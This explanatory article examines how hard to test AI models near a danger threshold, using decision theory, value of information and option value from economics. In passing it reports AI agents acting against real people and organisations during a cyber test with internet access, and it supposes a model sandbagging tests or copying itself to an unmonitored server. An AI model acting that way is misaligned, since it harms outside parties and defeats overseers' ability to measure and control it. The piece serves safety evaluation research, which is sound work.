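# How Hard to Test AI Systems Near a Danger Threshold: Weighing What Tests Reveal Against the Harm They Can Cause

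## What it means to test an AI system near a danger threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. These evaluations typically test whether a model can break into computer networks, help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out AI research without human direction. Developers, government institutes, non-profit groups and specialist firms run them on the most capable new models, usually before release. The results inform the developer's decisions about which protections to give the model, whether to release it, and whether to build a more capable one.

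Testing an AI system near a danger threshold can itself cause harm. A model skilled enough at hacking to need a hacking test may also be skilled enough to cause damage during the test, and AI agents (models that act over many steps with software tools) did so several times in 2026. The people in charge therefore have to decide how hard to probe, when to stop, and sometimes whether to build the next model at all. These decisions are hardest when the harm they fear can't be undone.

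### What an evaluation looks like

Developers use three main test designs, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The simplest compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that developers have already judged safe enough. A more demanding design tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think an ordinary person lacks and would need to cause the harm. The most direct simulates a long stretch of the harmful act from beginning to end. Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do instead of what it can do, such as whether it lies or takes on work nobody assigned it.

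The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example of a simulated test in December 2026. It built Zero Energy, which imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model started on a single attacking machine, with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its only goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division's Windows systems. AISI gave it no further guidance and, unlike in an earlier, easier simulation, planted no route for it to find.

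Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. These results need careful interpretation because a setup error placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, no human defenders were watching, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

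### Why developers set thresholds in advance

A result of twelve successes in twelve attempts does not determine what a developer should do next. Several large developers have tried to settle that in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which name the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without stronger protections. Some frameworks require specified safeguards for a model that reaches a named ability, while others call for a second assessment of the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI calls its top level for cyber ability "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

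There are practical reasons to set the threshold early. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favorably.

A company's line is only a proxy for the danger threshold, the level of capability beyond which a system could cause severe harm that cannot be undone. Nobody can choose where that threshold lies, as a company can with its own line, and nobody knows its location very precisely. A near-threshold model is one that the available evidence does not clearly place on either side. OpenAI was in a similar position with respect to its own line before it released GPT-6 Astra, when preliminary results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level.

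### Test intensity

Test intensity means how hard evaluators probe a system. It has five main components: the number of runs, the length of each run, the work put into drawing out the model's full ability, whether the evaluators switch safeguards off, and how much of the real world the model can reach. More of any of these tends to raise two things together. One is what the evaluators learn. The other is the test hazard, the probability that the test itself causes the harm. (A hazard, in general, is the probability of a given harm per unit of something: per hour, per run, or per step up in capability.)

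The number of runs is the easiest component to quantify. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack but succeeds in only 5% of attempts. Ten independent runs reveal the ability with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and sixty runs reveal it with probability 95%. The same formula applies to accidents. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm outside the test, sixty runs carry a chance of about 0.6%. Another sixty runs add less than five percentage points to the chance of finding the ability and another 0.6 points to the chance of an accident. As runs are added, the chance of finding the ability levels off, while the chance of an accident, as long as it is small, keeps growing at nearly the same rate.

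Run length works in much the same way. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. If AISI had ended every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. A longer run also contains more actions, any of which may stray out of bounds. Money was hardly a constraint, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, but time often is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with Astra, although a voluntary standard among evaluators is that 20 or more are often needed.

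Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It includes better prompts, better tools and extra training, and it can greatly change a test result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one case. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and its success rate rose to 71% with one attempt per flaw and 100% with several.

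Elicitation adds hazard because tools and extra training can make a system more capable than the one the evaluators received, not just uncover abilities it already had. Barnett and Thiergart point out that improvements after training can bring dangerous abilities even when a developer spends no more computing power on training. An evaluator who elicits hard enough therefore moves the model closer to the threshold while trying to measure how far away it is. A version specially trained for dangerous tasks is also an attractive target for theft.

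Safeguards hide a model's abilities, because a model that refuses a task can score as low as one that can't do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and lists testing a version of the model without refusals as one remedy. But this makes the test riskier, because the refusals would also have blocked some harmful actions.

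The most visible way to make a test more hazardous is to give the model access to the real world. AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of 122 runs of one such exercise in July 2026, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The hazard of a test therefore depends on the model as well as the set-up, so the same set-up becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

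The components can vary separately, however. In the Zero Energy test, AISI left the safeguards off and let the runs go on for days, but it turned off internet access. Careful containment can lower the hazard with little loss of knowledge. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about outside evaluators. It argues that fuller access helps them miss fewer dangerous abilities, and that developers can probably reduce the resulting security problems with technical measures and safeguards that other industries already use. But a test that stays away from real systems cannot show everything a model would do to them.

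### Three options

A developer with a near-threshold model can do one of three things.

The developer can test further, which takes time and adds test hazard. Afterwards it still has to choose between the other two options, though perhaps with better evidence.

The developer can scale without further testing, which means building a more capable model, usually with more computing power, based on the evidence it already has. The new model could be dangerous even before its release. Barnett and Thiergart note that training a powerful, misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') and using it only inside the company could lead to loss of control, for example if the model copied itself to a server that nobody monitors.

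Or it can refrain from scaling, whether or not anyone knows where the threshold lies. This has a downside too, because capable models also do useful work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a US defence research competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The risk can also still grow without scaling, since better tools can raise the abilities of an existing model.

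### Why trial and error fails for irreversible harm

People learn about most technologies by trial and error, and ordinary AI testing works the same way. After the July incident, AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Trial and error worked here because people survived the error, noticed it, and could still change what they did next.

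An irreversible catastrophe removes the last of these conditions and perhaps all of them. Suppose again, for illustration, that each step up in capability carries a 1% chance of an accident. If the harm is reversible, the developer suffers one accident, finds the fault and continues at a lower hazard. If it is irreversible, 100 such steps carry a 63% chance of catastrophe, and the developer has no later steps in which to apply the lesson. Fifty steps without an accident are only weak evidence that a technology is safe, because one with a 1% hazard per step would have the same record about 60% of the time.

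Irreversibility alone is not enough, because some irreversible harms, such as most file leaks, are not catastrophic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's criteria for the capability areas that its framework covers, which require the harm to be severe as well as "instantaneous or irremediable". The criteria presumably include instantaneous harm because it leaves no time to correct anything as it happens.

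### What a test shows and what the developer wants to know

A developer cannot safely find the danger threshold by crossing it, so it wants to know how far away the threshold is. Tests do not measure this distance, because they give only a lower bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves a model has at least the ability it showed, but a failure does not prove that the ability is missing, since better tools or more attempts might have produced a success. AISI described its own Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

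Let *a* be the ability that a test has shown, *c* the model's true ability and *T* the danger threshold, all on one scale. The test establishes that *a* ≤ *c*. The developer wants to know the safety margin, *T* − *c*, but can calculate only an upper bound on it, *T* − *a*. A developer who treats this bound as the margin itself overestimates the margin by *c* − *a*, the ability that the test failed to draw out.

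In September 2026, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). By December, the same model had broken into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The later result does not refute the earlier one, because the targets were different and AISI's had the setup error. But it does show that a developer could not safely have relied much on the earlier, reassuring result.

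The threshold is also uncertain, and it depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and each actor's resources to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has very few, so the same model may get the laboratory to the gate but leave the novice well short of it. A developer therefore wants to know several distances to the threshold, one for each kind of user and one for the model acting on its own.

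A failed attempt to elicit an ability still carries information, though Barnett and Thiergart's point is sometimes overstated to suggest otherwise. If a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and that a good test would reveal the ability, if present, nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. But the rate at which tests miss abilities is itself a guess, because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, no principled method exists to tell whether evaluators have drawn out all that a model can do. This uncertainty matters less for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. It matters much more for a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found or deliberately perform badly in a test that it recognises.

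### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about how hard to test comes from several fields, none of which covers the whole problem. Decision theory gives rules for when information is worth gathering, and economists have modelled how fast to advance toward a danger whose location is unknown. Computer scientists have algorithms, backed by proofs, that explore only where the data show it is safe. Engineers and doctors have long experience testing things that must not fail. Experiments on language models measure how well small models predict the behavior of larger ones and how much more testers find with extra effort. Incident reports and written rules are now available too.

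There are only a few counts of test hazard itself. AISI's was 10 runs in 122. Anthropic, another large developer, reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The two rates differ by a factor of several thousand, probably mostly because of the set-ups. AISI's figure comes from a single exercise with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic's comes from a review of a very large number of runs. Neither count includes a catastrophe. No experiment appears to have measured the probability that a test sets off an irreversible one, and it is hard to see how one could, since measuring it directly would require the event to happen. Even 141,000 runs without a catastrophe would only make it likely that the probability is below about 1 in 47,000 per run, for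 models no more capable than the ones tested.

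## The basic calculation: when a test is worth its own risk

Decision theorists measure what a test is worth by the difference between how well someone expects to do with its result and without it, which they call the value of information. Ronald Howard, an engineer and early decision analyst, calculated it in 1966 for a company bidding on a contract. If the company learns its rivals' lowest bid, it can bid just below that, or stay out when the bid is too low to cover the company's costs. The information is worth the extra profit the company expects to make by using it. If the company would do the same thing whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing.

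*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) treats the choice of a test as a game with four moves. The decision maker picks an experiment, chance supplies a result, the decision maker picks an act, and chance reveals the true state of the world. The decision maker solves the game backwards, finding the best act for each possible result and then choosing the experiment with the highest average payoff after subtracting its cost.

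### A test that does no harm

Suppose a developer has a model near the danger threshold and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, meaning that scaling it would cause the irreversible harm. Scaling gains 1 if the model is safe and loses 20 if it is unsafe. Not scaling has a value of 0. These numbers, like those in all the worked examples below, are made up.

Without a test, scaling is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the developer refrains and gets 0.

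Suppose that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.81, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes is 0.01. If the developer scales only after a pass, the expected value is 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.61. After a failure, the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so the developer does not scale. The test is therefore worth 0.61. A perfect test would be worth 0.9, because the developer could then scale every safe model and no unsafe one.

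### Good's theorem and the premise that fails

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by accepting free information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to bet with more evidence instead of less. Several people had reached similar results before Good. Ramsey gave a proof in a short note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which was unpublished when he died in 1930. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931.

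The proof compares two sums. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H, P(E|H) the probability of result E if H is true, and u(A,H) the payoff of act A if H is true. Then

Σ_E max_A Σ_H P(H) P(E|H) u(A,H) ≥ max_A Σ_E Σ_H P(H) P(E|H) u(A,H).

The agent picks the best act for each result on the left side, and one act for all results on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent there could still choose the same act every time. In the example, the left side is 0.61 for a pass plus 0 for a failure, and the right side is 0, the larger of −1.1 and 0. The two sides are equal only when the same act is best after every result.

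Ahmed and Salow state the proof's premises in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free in every sense, so that making it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities. Making it also must not affect any event on which the success of an available act depends, although it may change what the agent believes about those events.

A dangerous test violates both conditions. Refraining is worth 0 to a developer who never tested, but a developer who tests and then refrains may already have caused the loss. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates the same failure with a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader can look at a free plot summary first, but it gives away the villain and makes the novel less enjoyable.

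The usual Bayesian reply, as Wheeler summarises it, is that such cases are not real exceptions, because they involve a hidden cost of learning and become ordinary trade-offs once that cost is made explicit. Raiffa and Schlaifer's framework can already handle most of this, since its payoff depends on the experiment and the result as well as on the final act. Their example is a factory inspector who destroys the items he inspects and should count the good ones he destroys as a cost of the test.

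But they also assume that the chance of each state of the world does not depend on the choice of experiment. Elicitation can break this assumption because extra training may turn a safe model into an unsafe one, in which case the 10% in the example no longer holds after the test. The calculation below leaves this case out, so it somewhat understates the danger of tests that involve heavy elicitation.

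### The break-even test hazard

Suppose that testing an unsafe model triggers the loss with probability *h*, and that testing a safe model does no harm. The loss counts once, because a catastrophe during the test leaves nothing for later scaling to destroy. With probability 1 − *h* the test goes off without harm, and the developer still scales an unsafe model if the test misses it, which happens one time in ten. The test is then worth

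0.81 − 0.1 × 20 × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.1] = 0.61 − 1.8*h*.

Testing is worthwhile while *h*, the probability that the whole test causes the loss if the model is unsafe, is below 0.61/1.8, or about 0.34. This is the break-even test hazard. Since the developer thinks one model in ten is unsafe, it would accept an overall chance of up to about 3.4% that the test causes the loss.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe, *G* the gain, *L* the loss, *s* the chance that a safe model passes and *q* the chance that the test catches an unsafe one. If the developer would otherwise refrain, the break-even hazard is

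*h** = [(1 − *p*)*sG* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*] / (*pqL*).

A hazard of one in three seems very high, and it comes from setting the loss at 20. A loss of twenty times the benefit of one model would be a bad accident, but hardly what people mean by an irreversible catastrophe.

If the loss is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, a model that passes still has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. The average loss from scaling it would be about 12, against a gain of about 1. The developer would not scale whether the model passed or failed, so the test is worth nothing, even if it is harmless. To have any value, the test must catch more than about 99.2% of unsafe models, since 100 × (1 − *q*) has to be smaller than 0.81.

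A test that catches 99.9% has a value of 0.71 if harmless, and is worth running only if *h* is below about 0.7%. The larger loss therefore requires a test that is both much more accurate and much safer. These requirements conflict, because probing harder to improve accuracy also raises the test hazard.

### How many runs to do

So far the test has been a single event, done or not done. Test intensity is a matter of degree, and the simplest way to represent it is as a number of runs *n*. Assume that the benefit of testing is *A*(1 − e^(−*an*)), where *A* is the value of a test with unlimited runs and *a* measures how quickly runs reveal what there is to find. Assume also that each run costs *c*, which covers money, staff time and the expected harm (the hazard per run times the loss). The net value is

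*A*(1 − e^(−*an*)) − *cn*.

An extra run adds a benefit of *aA*e^(−*an*) and an expected harm of *c*. Setting these equal gives the best number of runs, *n** = ln(*aA*/*c*)/*a*. If *c* is at least *aA*, even the first run adds more expected harm than benefit, and the developer should not test at all.

With *A* = 0.61, *a* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.005, the best number is about 36 runs, with a net value of 0.33. Doubling the runs to 72 lowers the net value to 0.23. Doubling *c* lowers the best number by only ln(2)/*a*, or about 14 runs. The best number also falls if *a* is much smaller or much larger. It drops to 20 when runs reveal little (*a* = 0.01), because additional runs are hardly worth doing, and to 16 when they reveal a lot (*a* = 0.2), because the developer soon knows enough.

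The size of the loss again matters most. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the loss, and that this expected harm is the only downside of testing. With a loss of 20, the expected harm is 0.002 per run, and the developer should do about 54 runs. With a loss of 1,000, the expected harm is 0.1 per run. Even a perfect test is worth only 0.9, so more than nine runs could never be worth their risk. Nine runs would usually miss an ability that shows up in 5% of attempts, so the developer should do none.

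The exponential curve is an assumption, but it has some theoretical support. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models danger as a single scale and assumes that evaluators take the highest level any test detects as their estimate. Each level of danger has a test sensitivity *r*, roughly the rate at which tests detect an AI system that has reached it. If *r* is constant, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*), where *d* is how far past the threshold the system has gone.

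If extra runs raise *r* in proportion, this is the same curve as above, with *a* proportional to *d*. An AI model far past the threshold is then easy to catch, but *a* is very small for one just past it, so the condition *c* < *aA* may fail. Each run therefore reveals least about the AI models whose status is most in doubt. This mathematical model depends on evaluators being able to rank all dangers on one scale, which is doubtful when the dangers are as different as hacking and biology.

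A better reason to distrust the curve is that it rises fastest at the start. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, revisit a 1984 result that the value of information can instead start out flat, so that a little information is worth nothing even when a lot would be valuable. In the example with the loss of 20, a test that was right less than 69% of the time would have no value, because the developer would refrain even after a pass.

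The same thing happens with repeated runs. Suppose that each run on an unsafe model reveals the danger with probability 5% and that a safe model never fails. After *n* clean runs, scaling is worth 0.9 − 2 × 0.95ⁿ, which is negative until the sixteenth run, so the first fifteen runs are worthless unless the developer does more. If each run has an expected harm of 0.005, the best number is about 59, partly because this test raises no false alarms and so is worth more. A developer who considered only whether the first run was worth its harm would wrongly conclude that it shouldn't test.

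In practice, the developer does not have to fix *n* in advance and can stop as soon as a run reveals the danger, which avoids the risk of the remaining runs. A rule to stop testing once an estimate is statistically precise enough does not account for the hazard or for whether more precision would change the decision.

### What a clean record can show

The calculation needs a numerical estimate of the hazard. Counting accidents usually gives zero when they are rare. For this case, statisticians have a rule of thumb called the rule of three: if an event has not happened in *n* independent runs, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/*n*.

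If the rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* runs is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*nx*). This is 5% when *nx* = ln 20, or about 3. Thirty-six clean runs, the optimum found above, therefore rule out only rates higher than about 8% at 95% confidence.

To show that the hazard is below the 0.7% break-even in the example with the loss of 1,000, the developer would need about 420 clean tests, all on unsafe models. Tests of safe models don't count, since by assumption they can't cause the loss. If the hazard were at the break-even level, those 420 tests would have a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe. So a developer can't establish a hazard this low by counting clean tests, and has to infer it from smaller accidents or from an analysis of how the sandbox could fail. Both are much less certain than a count.

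The rule also applies to the test's accuracy. To show that a test catches more than 99.2% of unsafe models, evaluators would have to try it on about 370 models they already knew were unsafe and catch every one, and they don't have that many. If the possible loss is about a thousand times the gain, a passed test probably can't justify scaling without other evidence that the model is safe.

The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent and that the rate stays the same. Neither assumption quite holds for AI tests. A hundred runs in one sandbox share any flaws in that sandbox, and a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

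### Dependence on the prior

The answer depends heavily on the developer's "prior", its estimate before testing that the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The table varies this prior and keeps the gain at 1, the loss at 20 and the test's accuracy at 90%.

| Prior chance that the model is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Value that a harmless test adds | Break-even test hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
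| 0.5% | Scale | 0 | None |
| 1% | Scale | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 5% | Refrain | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 10% | Refrain | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 20% | Refrain | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 30% | Refrain | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 40% | Refrain | 0 | None |

The test has value only for priors between about 0.6% and 31%. Below that range the developer would scale even after a failure, and above it the developer would refrain even after a pass. The break-even hazard peaks at about 0.89 when the prior is just under 5%, where the developer is indifferent between scaling and refraining.

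This means two people can agree about everything the test does and still disagree about whether to run it. Someone who thinks 1% of such models are unsafe should accept a 40% hazard, while someone who thinks 30% are unsafe should reject a 1% hazard. For a new kind of model, there is little data to show which of them is right, and a cautious test can't settle the question before they decide.

A developer might honestly say only that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 30%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with such imprecise beliefs, under the plausible decision theories for them. So for a developer who can't name a single prior, even a harmless test may not be worth doing.

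### Whether the result would change the decision

Good assumed that the agent will respond correctly to what it learns. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops part of this assumption and argues that agents who are unsure whether they will update their beliefs properly can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

A company with a launch date might realistically explain away a failed test and scale anyway. Suppose the developer in the first example, with the loss of 20, would do this with probability *r*. Scaling after a failure contributes 0.09 × 1 − 0.09 × 20 = −1.71, so the test is worth 0.61 − 1.71*r*. If *r* is above about 0.36, the developer would do better to neither test nor scale, even though the test is free and harmless. Competition can have a similar effect. Bova and colleagues list it among the barriers to useful testing because it can keep decision-makers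 from paying for good estimates and from acting on them.

Ahmed and Salow argue that "look before you leap" is the wrong advice in general, and that the correct advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Learning the answer is one way to do this, but a person can also set up a mechanism that acts on the answer without anyone learning it. Published safety frameworks are a weak version of such a mechanism, because companies can usually rewrite their own.

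Ahmed and Salow raise another problem, about attitudes to risk. In the first example, refraining gives exactly 0, while the free test gives 0.61 on average, with a 1% chance of losing 20. With these payoffs, standard expected-utility theory requires the developer to take the test. But many people dislike variability itself and prefer a sure thing by more than the theory allows, and some decision theorists think this is reasonable. Ahmed and Salow show that such a person may decline free evidence. They don't take a position on whether these preferences are rational, and the issue probably matters less here than the disagreement about the prior.

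### What happens without the test

A test's value depends on the alternative it is compared with, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. With the loss of 1,000 and the test that is right 90% of the time, scaling untested would lose 99.1 on average, while testing and then scaling after a pass would lose 9.2. A developer who treats scaling as the default would therefore value the test at about 90. But refraining loses nothing, so the test is worth nothing compared with refraining. A developer who scales after a pass still takes an expected loss of 9.2 that it could have avoided.

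Refraining may not be worth 0 either, because a rival may scale a similar model. With the earlier loss of 20, if a rival scales an equally risky model with probability *w* whenever this developer refrains, refraining is worth −1.1*w*. This assumes that the rival's model is unsafe exactly when this one is, and it counts gains and losses to everyone. The calculation ignores any new information that waiting may bring without a test.

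If the rival ignores the test result, the value of the test shrinks to 0.61 × (1 − *w*). When the rival is certain to go ahead, the test is worth nothing, because the developer's decision no longer affects the outcome. The break-even hazard stays at 0.34 for every *w* below 1, since some of the harm that the test might trigger would have come from the rival anyway. So "someone else will do it if we don't" does not by itself justify a more hazardous test.

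Competition can justify a riskier test if the rival would act on the result. Suppose the rival is certain to scale without a test, but a failed test would stop both companies. The alternative to testing is now worth −1.1, so a harmless test is worth 1.71 more than not testing, and the break-even hazard rises to 0.95. A developer who uses competition as a reason for risky testing therefore needs some evidence that its competitors would believe a bad result and stop. The break-even hazard is also this high mainly because the alternative is so bad. If both companies could agree to refrain, that would be worth 0 and would beat any test with a hazard above 0.34.

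## The value of waiting when scaling cannot be undone

The calculations so far gave refraining a fixed value, which leaves out the developer's option to scale later, perhaps knowing more. A developer that scales past the danger threshold cannot undo it. Economists worked out how to value the option to wait in the 1970s, in papers about land.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when better information will arrive later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers imply that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral.

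A planner who keeps the forest can still build the road after learning that the road is worth more, but a planner who builds the road can no longer use the knowledge that the forest was worth more. Economists call the resulting shift towards the reversible choice the irreversibility effect. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis explains that the effect depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If nobody is going to learn anything, this argument gives no reason to wait.

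In a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as reducing a project's benefits. The planner still weighs those benefits against the costs in the usual way, so an irreversible project can be justified.

### A two-period example

Suppose a developer can scale now or wait one period. Scaling now gains 3 in the first period. In the second, it gains another 10 if the new model is safe, which has a 70% probability, and loses 20 if it is unsafe. A developer that waits gains nothing in the first period but can still scale in the second, for the same gain of 10 or loss of 20.

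| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale now | 3 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 4 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 1, by scaling anyway | 1 |
| Wait and learn whether the model is safe | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7, by scaling only if it is safe | 7 |

If the developer will learn nothing, it should scale now, because waiting only gives up the 3. If it will learn whether the model is safe, it should wait, even though scaling now has a positive expected value.

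The prospect of learning raises the first-period gain needed to justify scaling now from anything above zero to more than 6, which is the expected loss that the knowledge lets the developer avoid (0.3 × 20). The later gain of 10 does not affect this threshold, because the developer collects it from a safe model whether it scales now or waits.

More generally, a developer that expects to learn the answer should scale now only if the first-period gain exceeds the chance of the loss times its size. With a gain of 3, the chance must be below 15% for a loss of 20 and below 0.3% for a loss of 1,000.

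### Quasi-option value and the financial option value

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. Hanemann gave it a precise form, and *Information and the concept of option value* relates it to the value of information. Let *X* be the payoff from scaling in the second period, and let waiting forever be worth 0. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*]),

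where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. In the example this is 7 − 1 = 6. The first term lets the developer choose after learning *X*, and the second makes it choose on the average. The difference can't be negative, for the same reason that free evidence can't hurt in Good's theorem.

The 7 already includes the quasi-option value, so a developer that has worked out what it would do after each possible discovery should not add another 6 for flexibility. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and is not a separate benefit to estimate and add.

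The value of waiting can also be fairly small. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical example about a remote area of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at about $0.8 billion, with a quasi-option value of about $0.3 billion. The planner should therefore develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.3 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop for any positive difference.

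In finance, a call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) pointed out that a company with an investment opportunity holds something similar. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes their option value as the best the company can do if it may invest now or later, learning in the meantime, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the scaling example, the option value is 7 − 4 = 3.

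In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two option values are equivalent. He subtracts one expression from another and cancels the terms they share, which works only if waiting is better even without learning. In the scaling example, waiting isn't better without learning, and the two values are 6 and 3. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the two differ.

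The Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value lead to the same decision if the developer uses them correctly. The Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, so the developer should wait. The quasi-option value, 6, must be added to the value of being able to scale later without having learned anything, 1. Traeger's rule is to scale now only if the expected value of doing so exceeds this sum. That expected value is 4, which is less than 7, so this rule also favors waiting. A developer that compared the expected value of scaling now with the quasi-option value alone would scale too early whenever the expected value was between 6 and 7.

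### When only a test reveals the answer

Now suppose the developer can find out whether the model is safe only by testing it, which takes the first period. The test is worth 3, because the developer's best alternative is to scale now for 4. Comparing the test with waiting without learning, which is worth 1, would give 6, but no developer in that position would choose to wait without learning.

Quasi-option value is the wrong budget for testing here because it assumes the developer will wait. Fisher and Hanemann show that it is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information, which does not assume this. A developer that budgeted the quasi-option value of 6 for testing would accept up to twice as much cost and harm as the test could justify.

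The budget of 3 has to cover both the ordinary cost of the test and its hazard. A test that costs *c* in money and staff time, and has probability *h* of triggering the loss of 20 when the model is unsafe, is worth running if *c* + 6*h* is below 3. The break-even hazard is 50% when *c* is 0 and 33% when *c* is 1.

With a loss of 1,000, scaling now would lose 290 on average, so without a test the developer does better not to scale, which yields 0. A harmless test is now worth 7, because the developer still collects the 10 if the model is safe and avoids the loss if it isn't. But each percentage point of hazard reduces that value by 3, so the break-even hazard is only about 2.3%. These figures assume the test is always right, which considerably overstates its value.

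### Scaling by degrees

The irreversibility effect always holds in these models when the choice is all or nothing. But a developer can also choose how much larger to make its next AI system, and then the prospect of learning can justify a larger first step.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition for telling whether better information later makes the best first step larger or smaller. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, restate it in terms of the marginal value of the first step, meaning how much a slightly larger step now changes the value of the best choice later. This marginal value depends on what the decision maker will believe by then. Better information never makes the best first step larger if the marginal value is a concave function of those beliefs (one that curves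 downward), and never makes it smaller if the function is convex (curving upward).

This works because better information spreads out the beliefs the decision maker might end up with, while their average stays the same. This spread lowers the average of a concave function of those beliefs and raises the average of a convex one. Irreversibility itself does not appear in the condition.

In one of Epstein's cases, a company buys machinery now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price leads it to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Narain and colleagues argue that economists have been too quick to see results like this as exceptions to the irreversibility effect. Several conditions thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, they argue, so it may hold even when those conditions fail.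 But their paper, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), still reports that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

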